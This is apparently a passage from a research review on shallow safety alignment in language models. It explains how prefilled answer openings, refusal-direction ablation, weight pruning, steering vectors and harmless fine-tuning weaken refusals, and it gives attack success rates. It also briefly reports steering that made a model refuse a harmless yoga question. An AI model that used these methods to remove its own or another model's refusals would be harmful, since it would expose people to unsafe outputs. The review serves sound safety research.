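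Given 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 per cent of the time, and a Gemma model opened with "I am unable" 96.7 per cent of the time. The researchers then wrote the first words of each answer for the base versions of Llama and Gemma, which had no safety training. The table shows how often the finished answers were harmful.

| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
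|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

A few words of apology made a model without safety training almost as safe on this test as one with it. Safety training could therefore work mostly by making those words likely, and two further experiments suggest that it does. In one, researchers compared the predictions of the base and safety-trained models at each token of ready-made harmful answers and found that the KL divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later on. In the other, they gave Llama-2-7B-Chat the beginning of a harmful answer to continue. The result was harmful 42.1 per cent of the time when they supplied five tokens and 57.0 per cent when they supplied 40.

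Suppose a base model gives the first token of a harmful answer a probability of 50 per cent and, given that token, the rest of the answer a probability of 80 per cent. The whole answer then has a probability of 40 per cent. If safety training cuts only the first token's probability, to 0.1 per cent, the whole answer falls to 0.08 per cent and the model looks very safe. If customisation later raises the first token to 25 per cent, the whole answer returns to 20 per cent, because safety training never made the rest of it less likely.

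### Why the training stays near the start

Part of the cause is the training data. Qi and colleagues point out that people who write example answers have no reason to write one that starts helping with a crime and then refuses. Reinforcement learning has a similar gap because a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is almost never penalised for what would follow one.

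The mathematics of SFT adds to this, because the tokens that a model is unlikely to write have the most influence on training. Before SFT, "cannot" might have a probability of only 5 per cent at the start of an answer, while "that" might have a probability of 95 per cent after "I cannot help with". The base model can already finish a refusal, so SFT mostly makes it more likely to start one.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, prove a version of this for both SFT and DPO. Their proof assumes that the base model becomes almost certain of each next token once an answer has begun. In the two Llama models they measured, the probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens but only to around 50 per cent, so later tokens should still receive some training.

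*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements that fit this weaker version. For Llama-3.1-8B, the KL divergence between the safety-trained and base models was about 1.8 at the start of an answer and about 0.5 later. Safety training had therefore also changed the model's predictions for later tokens, but by less.

### How an attack and a customisation compound

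If the opening decides the answer, the safety margin depends on how strongly the model favours a refusal there. Log-odds are a convenient scale for this:

log-odds of refusal = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

Here p is the probability that the model opens with a refusal. At log-odds of 0, a refusal is as likely as not, and each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Suppose a model's log-odds are 4 for some harmful request, a jailbreak lowers them by 2, and a customisation lowers them by 3.

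| Situation | Log-odds | Opens with a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, direct request | 4 | 98% |
| Original model, jailbreak | 2 | 88% |
| Customised model, direct request | 1 | 73% |
| Customised model, jailbreak | −1 | 27% |

The jailbreak lowers the original model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points and the customised model's by 46, although it subtracts the same 2 points from each model's log-odds of refusing. Subtracting from these log-odds multiplies the odds of an answer, by 7.4 for the jailbreak, 20 for the customisation, and about 148 for both together. The original model's log-odds are high enough that losing 2 points lowers its refusal rate only slightly, but customisation has already removed that margin.

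A smaller loss would be easier to miss. If the customisation lowered the log-odds of refusal by only 1, refusals of the direct request would fall from 98 to 95 per cent, while refusals under the jailbreak would fall from 88 to 73 per cent.

Some of the earlier steering results follow this pattern quite closely. When Goyal and Daumé steered Llama-3.1-8B to refuse fewer harmless requests, its safety score fell from 97 to 93 per cent on direct requests and from 55 to 27 per cent under jailbreaks. If we treat these scores as probabilities, their log-odds fell by 0.9 and 1.2. Much the same change to the model could therefore have caused both the 4-point drop and the 28-point drop.

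Other results fit the example less well. The compliance vector that Xiong and colleagues tested on Llama 3 raised the log-odds of attack success by 3.4 on direct requests but only 0.6 under an automated attack. For Gemma the figures were 2.3 and 1.8. This could be because an attack success rate averages over requests with different margins, because an attacker that keeps rewording a request doesn't reduce the margin by a fixed amount, or because a model can open without refusing and still give a harmless answer. The example explains why damage often shows up more under attack, but it can't predict the size of the effect.

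### What harmless fine-tuning does to the opening

Qi and colleagues also looked at which part of an answer harmless fine-tuning changes most. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on Samsum, a set of conversations with summaries, and on a set of questions with matching database queries. Training made the largest corrections at the first few tokens, because the chat model gave very high probability to openings like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas the training examples went straight to the summary or the query. The researchers suggest that the corrections that removed these openings also disrupted refusals, which begin at the same tokens.

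The timing of the loss supports these explanations. The attack success rate on direct requests rose from 1.5 to 22.1 per cent in the first ten steps of training on Samsum, and only to 25.5 per cent after more than 600 steps. With training on the database queries, it reached 13.6 per cent after ten steps and 14.9 per cent by the end.

If large early steps cause the damage, smaller ones should prevent much of it. The same paper reports a test of this, in which the learning rate rose gradually over the first ten steps, a common practice called warm-up. With warm-up, the attack success rate after training on Samsum was 3.8 per cent, compared with 23.4 per cent without it. After training on the database queries, it was 3.3 per cent, compared with 15.4 per cent. The models did their tasks equally well either way.

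This result supports the explanation but makes the problem look less serious, since a routine setting removed most of the damage. It is also consistent with Kim and colleagues' argument that poor settings are often to blame. However, these tests used only direct requests, and a model can do well on those even after losing much of its margin. Even without warm-up, Gemma's attack success rate rose only from 1.8 per cent to at most 2.9 per cent on any of three harmless data sets, though its learning rate was a quarter of Llama's.

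The researchers also gave Llama extra training on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. When they later fine-tuned this model on Samsum without warm-up, its attack success rate was 2.1 per cent, compared with 23.4 per cent without the extra training. Safety training that extends beyond the first words of an answer seems to survive customisation better, although the extra examples also included ordinary refusals, which may have contributed to the improvement.

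### Later evidence about depth

Research since 2024 has generally confirmed that safety training mainly affects the early tokens of an answer, at least with standard methods. How far into the answer the effect extends depends on the method. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), standard DPO made the tokens of unsafe answers less likely even at positions 20 to 100, with an average score of 3.3 on the paper's measure of suppression. Training in stages raised this score to 9.0.

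The important tokens can also come later in a response. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that writes an assessment of the request before deciding whether to answer. The model's predictions differed from those of an unaligned version throughout the assessment, most of all near the token that states the decision. The critical point is probably wherever a model decides whether to answer or refuse. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, so measurements of the first few tokens in Llama 2 may not apply directly to them.

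Lyu and colleagues argue that depth is not the whole problem. In their tests, inserting a short harmful passage partway through an answer could make the rest harmful, even after a long refusal. They attribute this to language models' general tendency to continue whatever they have just written, which can take over at any point in an answer. Korznikov and colleagues saw something similar without inserting any text. When they steered a model towards "brand identity", it declined to write a scam email and then wrote one.

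A model with shallow refusals can still tell harmful text from harmless text late in an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn deep into a harmful answer, the activations at that marker contain a clear signal of harmfulness. The signal grows clearer as the answer gets longer.

The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that the evidence is compatible with shallow alignment in selected models, but that researchers shouldn't generalise beyond the versions they tested. That caution seems right, since most of the detailed measurements come from a few Llama and Gemma models.

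### A direction for refusal

A model computes its opening words from the activations it forms while reading the request. These activations differ between harmful and harmless requests. Xiong and colleagues found that a linear classifier, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, could separate the two kinds of request with high accuracy across the model's layers.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, showed that one such difference affects the model's behaviour. They averaged a model's activations over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other at each layer and at several token positions after the instruction. From the resulting candidate directions, they kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions.

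Adding the resulting vector to the activations made models refuse harmless requests. When asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that such information could be dangerous. Suppressing the direction made models answer harmful requests that they had previously refused. This held across 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights, some of which had learned to refuse mainly through fine-tuning and others through preference optimisation. Since these interventions changed the behaviour both ways, the direction helps cause refusal and is not just a by-product of it.

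Xiong and colleagues use the idea to explain how an unrelated vector could weaken refusals. Suppose a model refuses when a safety score is high enough:

safety score = w · h

Here h is the activation vector and w is a vector pointing from harmless requests towards harmful ones. The dot again means multiplying number by number and adding up. Steering replaces h with h + αv, so the score becomes:

new safety score = w · h + α(w · v)

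The change in the score depends only on the steering strength and on how far v points along w. For example, suppose w is (2, −1) and a harmful request has activations of (3, 2), so its score is 4. Adding a steering vector of (−1, 1) at a strength of 1 changes the score by −3, to 1. If the score were also the log-odds of refusal, the refusal rate would fall from 98 to 73 per cent, as in the earlier example. A longer vector, (2, 4), would leave the score unchanged, because 2 × 2 − 1 × 4 = 0. By this reasoning, the purpose of a steering vector has no bearing on how much it changes the score.

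In a real model, later layers transform the activations in ways that no single sum captures, and refusal involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found different directions for 11 kinds of refusal, although steering along any of them produced nearly the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. According to a review in *Minionese* (2026), other researchers found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. A jailbroken model's activations may still mark a request as harmful even when the model answers it.

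Format requirements can affect refusal even without steering. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) found that models refuse fewer multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge when they have to answer with a single letter. A JSON vector might weaken refusals for a similar reason, by making the answer start with a bracket instead of an apology.

### The tests in *Steering Externalities*

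Xiong and colleagues tested both explanations on the compliance and JSON vectors. To test the role of the opening words, they collected 125 harmful answers from another model and used KL divergence to measure how much steering changed Llama 3's and Gemma's predictions at each token. The change was largest at the first few tokens and then quickly levelled off. The early peak was especially high for harmful requests.

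Shallow alignment would produce this result, but so would other causes. KL divergence measures how much the probabilities changed, not whether refusals became less likely. A JSON vector should change the first token of any answer, harmful or not. Later tokens are also easier to predict from the text before them, so almost any change to a model might affect them less. The higher peak for harmful requests is better evidence, but measuring the probability of refusal words directly would be more convincing.

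The researchers plotted activations from layer 30 using t-SNE, a method that arranges long vectors as points on a flat map and tries to keep similar vectors close together. They then drew a line on the map between harmful and harmless requests. Compliance steering moved 60.8 per cent of the harmful requests to the harmless side, and JSON steering moved 58.2 per cent.

These percentages are weak evidence that steering makes harmful requests resemble harmless ones, for several reasons:

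- The map squeezes thousands of numbers into two. t-SNE mostly preserves which points are neighbours, so distances across the map and the shapes of the groups can be misleading. The layout can also change with the settings and with the points included.
- The line exists only on the map. The model makes no decision there, and a point that crosses the line may not have crossed any boundary that affects refusal.
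- Steering shifts every request it touches. If the shift has nothing to do with harmfulness, the steered points still have to land somewhere on the map, and many could land on the harmless side by chance. Steering with vectors known to leave refusals intact would show how often this happens.
- The crossings don't match the behaviour. The two vectors moved nearly the same share of requests across the line, but on direct requests the compliance vector caused between 1.4 and 1.9 times as many harmful answers as the JSON vector.

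A better test would calculate w · v for many steering vectors, using every dimension of the activations, and check whether it predicts the loss of refusals. Later work comes close to this.

### Does overlap with the refusal direction predict the harm?

Li and colleagues audited nine steering vectors on six models and measured each vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. They then checked whether this similarity predicted how fast the attack success rate rose with steering strength under a jailbreak that dictates the start of the answer.

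In five of the six models, a steering vector's similarity to the refusal direction accounted for at least 85 per cent of the variation between vectors in their effect on jailbreak success. Vectors that pointed against the refusal direction, such as sycophancy and self-awareness, made jailbreaks more successful, while those that pointed along it made them less successful. In the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, similarity accounted for only 2 per cent of the variation. Each model supplied just nine data points, and the researchers chose the jailbreak for the main analysis because it showed the clearest effect.

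A more direct test gave weaker evidence that the overlap causes the damage. Li and colleagues removed from each vector the part that lay along the refusal direction, then steered with what was left. In most cases, this reduced the average change in attack success by only 15 to 25 per cent, but it should have prevented most of the damage if the overlap were the cause. For Qwen2.5-14B under the same jailbreak, the average change fell from 20.6 to 17.4 percentage points. They suggest that refusal depends on other directions that the vectors still overlap with, or that later layers partly restore what was removed.

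Korznikov and colleagues compared the refusal direction with the 30 sparse-autoencoder features that had produced harmful answers to the most requests, and found no meaningful overlap. The average cosine similarity was 0.027. Llama-3.1-8B's activation vector has 4,096 numbers, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a similarity of about 0.016, positive or negative. The steering vectors were three-quarters as long as the average activation vector, so a similarity of 0.027 would push the activations along the refusal direction by only about 2 per cent of that average length. The researchers conclude that steering instead interferes with the more complex processing that produces a refusal. Their random vectors support this, because they should also have been almost at right angles to the refusal direction.

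The two findings can be reconciled. The feature test shows that a vector can cause harm without overlapping with the refusal direction. But it covers one layer of one model and includes only the most harmful features, so it can't show whether overlap predicts differences in harm between vectors. The audit shows that overlap predicts harm well for one family of vectors, made by contrasting answers about personality and attitudes. Large disturbances might do some damage in any direction, and overlap might add to that damage or offset it. But general disturbance can't easily explain why some vectors in the audit made models safer, or why most of that effect remained after the overlap was gone.

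The choice of model may also matter, because the safety-score formula seems to describe some models much better than others. The audit left out Llama-3.1-8B, the model in the feature test, but Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, compared it with two Qwen models in a follow-up. For the Qwen models, steering in one direction generally caused most of the loss of safety, as the formula predicts. Llama became less safe when steered in either direction. One automated attack's success rate against it rose by 14.3 percentage points at a steering strength of 1 and by 12.7 points at −1. If a single score controlled refusal, reversing the vector would have reversed the effect.

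Li and Kasneci also searched for a better direction to remove. They optimised it to keep refusal words as likely as in the unsteered model, preserve the intended steering effect and avoid extra refusals of harmless requests. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, averaged over three traits and seven conditions ranging from direct requests to automated attacks.

| Model | No steering | Steering | Steering, refusal direction removed | Steering, learned direction removed |
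|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

Removing the standard refusal direction helped Qwen2.5-14B considerably but did little for the other two models. Removing the learned direction eliminated nearly all the average damage in all three. A single direction can therefore be enough to control the harm, if it is the right one for that steering vector. This doesn't prove that the learned direction caused the harm. Both Qwen models ended up safer than without any steering, so the procedure probably added a push towards refusal as well as removing a push away from it.

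The procedure also connects the two explanations. On harmful requests, it measured only the probability of refusal words in the first four tokens of an answer. Protecting those tokens alone restored most of the models' resistance, including to three kinds of attack that the procedure had not used.

### Which routes each explanation covers

Evidence from both SFT and steering supports the explanation based on opening words. For SFT, the most direct evidence is the rapid early damage to Llama 2 and the effect of warm-up. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) applies a related idea. It identifies the 50 tokens whose probabilities differ most between a safety-trained model and its base, then restricts how much fine-tuning can change them. For steering, the evidence is the early peaks in KL divergence and the success of protecting the first four tokens.

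There is less evidence on preference optimisation. The proof by Lyu and colleagues covers how DPO teaches refusals but not how it damages them. Likelihood displacement can move probability from one opening to another, but the clearest demonstrations used one-word answers, where the opening is the whole answer. Nobody appears to have measured, token by token, how training on harmless preference pairs affects a model's refusals.

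The evidence for the activation explanation comes almost entirely from steering experiments. The refusal direction exists in models trained in different ways, so SFT or DPO could plausibly disturb it too, but its existence doesn't show that they do. The safety-score formula doesn't apply directly to these methods, because steering adds a known vector to the activations, whereas training changes the weights that compute them, and the resulting change in activations can differ from one request to the next.

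Both explanations are about refusal, which is only part of what customisation can damage. They don't cover emergent misalignment or the medical model that reversed its judgements after reading a contradictory narrative, because neither failure depended on the model becoming less likely to refuse.

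## How changes to the weights explain the loss and relate to steering

Fine-tuning and preference optimisation change a model's activations only by changing its weights, so a full explanation of the damage has to include the weights. Fairly good evidence suggests that refusals depend on a small set of weights, but protecting those weights has mostly failed to preserve the refusals. This counts against the popular idea that safety training occupies a small, separate part of the weights, which training for a new task overwrites by accident. If that were true, a developer could protect that part and train the rest freely.

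### A small set of weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for weights in two Llama 2 chat models that matter for refusing harmful requests but not for much else. They scored every weight twice, once on refusals of harmful requests and once on answers to ordinary instructions:

importance = |weight × slope of the loss with respect to that weight|

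The score estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. A weight of 0.5 where the loss has a slope of 0.2 scores 0.1, while a large weight that hardly affects the loss scores close to zero.

The researchers then switched off the weights that scored high for refusals but not for ordinary answers. Removing these weights, less than 3 per cent of the total, raised the ASR from about zero to more than 90 per cent. Average accuracy on six standard tests stayed above 50 per cent, compared with 58 per cent for the original 7B model.

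These weights exclude any that also scored highly on ordinary answers. When the researchers switched off the highest-scoring weights for refusals without this exclusion, accuracy fell to about 35 per cent, so many of the weights that matter most for refusing also matter for other tasks. This makes sense, because a model has to understand a request before it can recognise it as harmful.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether protecting the safety weights would preserve refusals. They fine-tuned the 7B model on a few harmless Alpaca examples while freezing the weights that scored highest for safety. The table shows the ASR on direct requests.

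| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing two-thirds of the weights barely helped when the model was trained on 100 examples. The researchers suggest that training creates new routes through the model that bypass the old safety mechanism.

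But this training was unusually destructive, since Kim and colleagues measured a far lower ASR after training a Llama 2 model on many more Alpaca examples. Freezing might work better against milder damage, and it helped somewhat when there were only ten examples.

### Safety and ability overlap

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, examined directions instead of individual weights. Moving along a direction changes many weights at once in fixed proportions. The researchers subtracted a base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version, then ranked the directions of the difference by size using singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into simpler parts. Some proposed defences treat the top directions as a "safety subspace" and restrict how later training can change the model along them.

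In five Llama and Qwen models, updates from harmful training data and updates from mathematics problems lay along these directions to the same extent. If the directions were specific to safety, the updates from harmful data should have lain along them more.

The researchers also trained models on a mixture of 80 per cent mathematics and 20 per cent harmful answers, then kept only part of the resulting update. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, with harmfulness scored from 1 to 5.

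| Part of the update kept | Maths accuracy | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 1.55 |
| Half the directions, chosen at random | 52% | 1.68 |
| Half the directions, the top ones from safety training | 55% | 1.80 |
| All | 60% | 2.16 |

The top directions accounted for more of the harm than random ones did, but also for more of the benefit. They seem to be directions in which any update has a large effect. A defence that removes them therefore removes some of the new ability along with the harm. Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the main directions of different updates. In models with ordinary safety training, the mathematics and harmful updates overlapped the most, more than the harmful and safety-training updates did.

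These results are compatible with those of Wei and colleagues, because refusals can depend on a small set of weights even if training can also weaken refusals by changing many other weights. However, Ponkshe and colleagues used deliberately harmful data, so their results apply only indirectly to accidental harm. They also tested only directions found by this kind of decomposition.

They also report that harmful and harmless prompts produce activations in overlapping regions. This does not rule out a refusal direction, because their measure compares the main directions in which each set of activations varies. Two sets can vary in much the same directions and still differ consistently along one of them.

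### How training can curve towards sensitive directions

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explains why training for an unrelated task might move a model along the directions in its weights that safety depends on. This needs explaining because a model has billions of weights, so if safety depends on only a few directions, such training should almost never move the model along them.

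They define safety as the log probability that a model gives to ideal answers, and approximate the loss of safety from a small move in one direction as:

loss of safety ≈ ½ × curvature × (distance moved)²

Curvature measures how quickly the model's predictions change as the weights move in a given direction. The researchers calculate it from the Fisher information matrix, which summarises the curvature in every direction. If a few directions have high curvature and the rest have almost none, only movement along those few changes the predictions much.

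A random update to the weights would be nearly harmless. On average, the share of its squared length that falls along a set of directions is the number of those directions divided by the number of weights. For 1,000 sensitive directions in a model with a billion weights, that is one millionth. But training updates aren't random, and their direction changes as the weights move.

Suppose a model has one task weight, *a*, and one safety weight, *s*, both starting at zero, and the new task has this loss:

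task loss = −a + 0.02 × a × s

At the start, the slope along *s* is zero, so training moves only *a*. As *a* grows, the slope along *s* becomes 0.02 × *a*, so training starts to move *s* as well. The table shows the result, assuming that training takes tiny steps, *s* has a curvature of 100 and safety was best when *s* was zero.

| Training time | Change in a | Size of change in s | Loss of safety |
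|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.16 | 1.28 |

The change in *s* grows with the square of training time. The loss of safety grows with the square of that change, so doubling the training time multiplies the loss by 16. A developer who checked only the first step would conclude that the task was unrelated to safety.

Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this result under three conditions: a few directions contain nearly all of the safety curvature, the first update is almost at right angles to them, and the curvature of the task loss bends later updates towards them. Early in training, the loss of safety then grows at least in proportion to:

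λ × γ² × t⁴

Here λ is the lowest curvature among the sensitive directions, γ measures how strongly training bends towards them, and t is training time. The result suggests that a defence would have to keep checking throughout training, because removing the sensitive part of an update once, at the start, is not enough.

### Doubts about the fourth-power law

The proof assumes that the original model already gives exactly the ideal answers, so any change in the relevant predictions makes it less safe. The researchers say that weaker conditions would be enough. Real models don't start out perfect, and in experiments by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, some gave fewer harmful answers after harmless fine-tuning.

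The proof also treats training as a smooth path made of infinitely small steps. Warming up the learning rate would then change only how fast the model moved along that path. Yet warm-up prevented most of the damage when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on conversation summaries, so large early steps seem to cause some damage that the theory leaves out.

Springer and colleagues tested only parts of the theory. They confirmed in their measurements that a few directions dominate the safety curvature, but they did not measure γ, which would have taken too much computing power, or test the fourth-power law. Nobody has shown that the third condition holds for ordinary fine-tuning, so it is premature to call the loss of safety inevitable.

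They did test whether movement along sensitive directions predicts harm. They fine-tuned two small models on seven data sets, then calculated an overlap score by putting the total weight change from each run into the curvature formula. A language model rated the harmfulness of the models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale of 1 to 5. The table shows some of the results for LoRA and for full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights.

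| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Conversation summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 maths problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |

With full fine-tuning, the overlap score mostly separated the harmless data sets from the dangerous ones. But the maths problems made Qwen almost as harmful as the bad medical advice did, even though the harmless data sets had much lower overlap scores. With LoRA, which many developers use, the score did not clearly track harm. Calculating the score also requires the finished weight change, so a developer can do it before testing a model's safety but not before training.

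Springer and colleagues conclude that all of the fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but the table shows that Llama's score did not change after LoRA training on summaries or maths problems.

Nikkumbh and colleagues applied different fractions of one finished update to Tiny Aya and measured the rise in flagged Korean answers. Their results provide a rough check on the curvature formula. The next table compares these results with two simple predictions based on the full update.

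| Share of update applied | Measured rise (points) | If harm grows with the square | If harm grows in a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 3.8 | 0.9 | 3.5 |
| Half | 5.5 | 3.5 | 7.1 |
| Three-quarters | 9.3 | 7.9 | 10.6 |
| All | 14.1 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

A straight line fits the smallest update better, but the margins of error are wide enough that the other two rows fit either prediction. The formula also concerns log probabilities, which do not necessarily change together with the number of flagged answers.

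### Flat curvature and a surviving refusal signal

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured the same kind of curvature at several stages of training but came to a different explanation. They also found that a few directions dominate, but safety training had reduced the curvature in most layers to about a hundredth of its earlier value. Refusals in the finished model therefore did not seem to depend on especially sharp directions.

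Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised the safety curvature of one matrix in the last layer 11-fold, while a similar measure for science questions rose only 1.2-fold. Across the experiments, fine-tuning on this amount of harmless data raised the attack success rate (ASR) from nearly zero to as much as 85.7 per cent.

Guo and colleagues argue that the fine-tuned model still detects harmful requests but that its last layers no longer turn this detection into a refusal. They converted the residual stream at each layer into word scores. After fine-tuning, the scores for refusal words still rose through the layers, but those for compliant words rose earlier and higher. Giving the model a fixed refusal-style opening halved the ASR without changing the weights. This fits the evidence that the first words of an answer largely determine the rest.

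The curvature results may be a symptom of the damage rather than its cause. Guo and colleagues calculated curvature from how steeply the log probability of a refusal changes with the weights. This slope is close to zero when the model is almost certain to refuse, and usually grows as refusals become less likely. Low curvature after safety training and high curvature after fine-tuning could therefore reflect how likely the model is to refuse at each stage.

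Guo and colleagues also tested whether a few unusual examples cause most of the damage by changing the weights in ways that oppose safety training. They compared random examples with those that conflicted most and least with safety training, and all three sets weakened refusals to a similar degree. Springer and colleagues found a difference in fully fine-tuned Llama: 100 Alpaca examples selected for their similarity to harmful data raised the harmfulness score to 3.70, compared with 1.76 for random ones. Selection can evidently make the damage worse in some models, but random harmless data can also cause it.

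### From a weight change to an activation shift

A change to the weights also shifts the activations, which makes it possible to compare training with steering. A simple layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. If training changes the matrix by ΔW, the layer computes:

(W + ΔW)x = Wx + ΔWx

Changing the weights by ΔW adds ΔWx to the original output, so the shift depends on the input x. Steering also adds a shift, αv, but this is the same for every input unless the software recalculates the strength α.

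The smallest possible LoRA correction has one vector, *a*, that reads the input and another, *b*, that sets the direction of the shift:

ΔWx = b × (a · x)

Suppose *a* is (0, 1) and *b* is (1, 2). The table compares this correction with steering along (1, 2) at a strength of 1.

| Input x | Shift from the weight change | Shift from steering |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 2) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
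| (0, 2) | (2, 4) | (1, 2) |
| (1, −1) | (−1, −2) | (1, 2) |

The two methods have the same effect only on the second input. The weight change does not affect the first input and pushes the last one in the opposite direction. Larger LoRA matrices can also make the direction of the shift vary from one input to the next.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, bring both methods into one formula. Many layers can include a bias, which is a fixed list of numbers added to the output, and adding a steering vector has the same effect as changing the bias:

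shift = ΔWx + Δb

Standard LoRA changes only the weight matrix, so its effect on a layer's output depends on the input. Steering changes only the bias. Other forms of fine-tuning can change both.

In the earlier safety-score formula, w · h, a fixed steering vector changes the score by the same amount for every request, while a weight change alters it by w · (ΔWx), which depends on the input x. A single fine-tune could therefore weaken refusals of one kind of request but not another, or weaken them more in Korean than in English. At least in this simple picture, testing a few requests would reveal less about a fine-tuned model than about a steered one.

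### Where the equivalence breaks down

The shift ΔWx is exact for one matrix, but a model passes the result through functions that are not straight lines, and then through more matrices that training may also have changed. Suppose a part of the model multiplies x by W₁, applies a function f and multiplies the result by W₂. For small changes to both matrices, the output changes by approximately:

W₂ × [f′(W₁x) × ΔW₁x] + ΔW₂ × f(W₁x)

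Here f′ is the slope of f. The left term is the effect of changing the first matrix, passed through the rest of the calculation, and the right term is the effect of changing the second matrix. The approximation leaves out terms that multiply one change by another, which are tiny only when both changes are small.

For example, let f square its input, and let W₁ be 2, W₂ be 3 and x be 1. The original output is 12. If both weights rise by 0.1, the formula predicts a rise of 1.6, and the actual rise is 1.67. If both weights rise by 1, the formula predicts a rise of 16, but the actual rise is 24.

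*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) derives a version of this formula for the more complicated layers in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. Steering the input to such a layer can reproduce changes like the term on the left, but not the contribution from ΔW₂, which enters later. Steering the layer's output can reproduce both.

They then trained a small function to calculate the right shift for each input. On average, this came within 0.2 to 0.9 per cent of the accuracy of full fine-tuning while training only 0.04 per cent as many parameters. Steering can therefore imitate fine-tuning quite closely if the shift can vary with the input, which a fixed vector does not allow.

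Even flexible steering can't always separate a transformer layer's result from its input. The layer adds the two together, and steering its output acts on the sum, whereas fine-tuning can change the result without touching the input. Adila and colleagues found that training fine-tuning and steering together performed up to 3.8 per cent better than either one alone.

These differences may explain why, in Cao and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on secure code weakened refusals but steering with the matching vector did not. The vector is an average shift, so it leaves out whatever varies between inputs, which may include the part of the change that weakened refusals. The vector also affected only some layers, which could be another reason.

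Weight changes and steering vectors behave similarly as their strength varies. Xu and colleagues trained both kinds of intervention to give a model traits such as psychopathy or an interest in power, then varied the strength. In each case, the trait grew steadily and then levelled off, while the general quality of the answers declined as the strength moved away from zero. They suggest that strong interventions push activations outside the region the model learned to handle in training. The weight changes in these experiments affected only one layer, whereas an ordinary fine-tune can alter dozens.

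### DPO as a shift in one direction

DPO comes closer to steering than SFT does, at least in simple cases. In the earlier three-word example, preferring No to Never pushed the hidden state in a direction that is the same for every prompt. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, describe 2025 work by Raina and others that extends this idea to DPO as a whole:

hidden state after DPO ≈ original hidden state + αd

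The direction d is roughly the same for every prompt, so the formula has the same form as the one for steering. This would help explain how DPO can weaken refusals in general after training on pairs about only a few subjects.

But the approximation depends on which answers are paired. In the three-word model, preferring No to Never favours Yes, but preferring No to Yes pushes along (3, −2), which lowers the score for Yes by 9 and raises the score for No by 4 for each unit of movement. A data set that mixes such pairs does not push in a single direction. For longer answers, the formula for the gap between two tokens is exact only at the first token where the answers differ.

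DPO also changes weights, so its effect can vary with the input like that of any other weight change. Jafari and colleagues show how this happens in attention, the part of a transformer that decides how much each token draws on earlier ones. It does so by multiplying a query vector, q, from one token by a key vector, k, from another. If training changes both, the result is:

(q + Δq) · (k + Δk) = q · k + q · Δk + Δq · k + Δq · Δk

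The last three terms depend on the two tokens, so the same weight change can redirect attention differently in every text. Jafari and colleagues used DPO to train LoRA matrices for attention and compared the average shifts with ordinary steering vectors for the same concepts. The shifts matched the steering vectors more closely for some concepts than for others.

DPO should therefore be most like a fixed shift when the training is light and all the pairs contrast the same two kinds of opening, such as a refusal and a compliant answer. Otherwise, a developer can't assume that DPO's effect on one harmful request will carry over to another.

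### How different training methods install refusal

The damage from a weight change may also depend on how the model's developer taught it to refuse. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, used three methods to train base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests: ordinary SFT, SFT on answers that first reason about whether the request is safe, and ORPO. The study examines how safety is installed rather than how it is lost.

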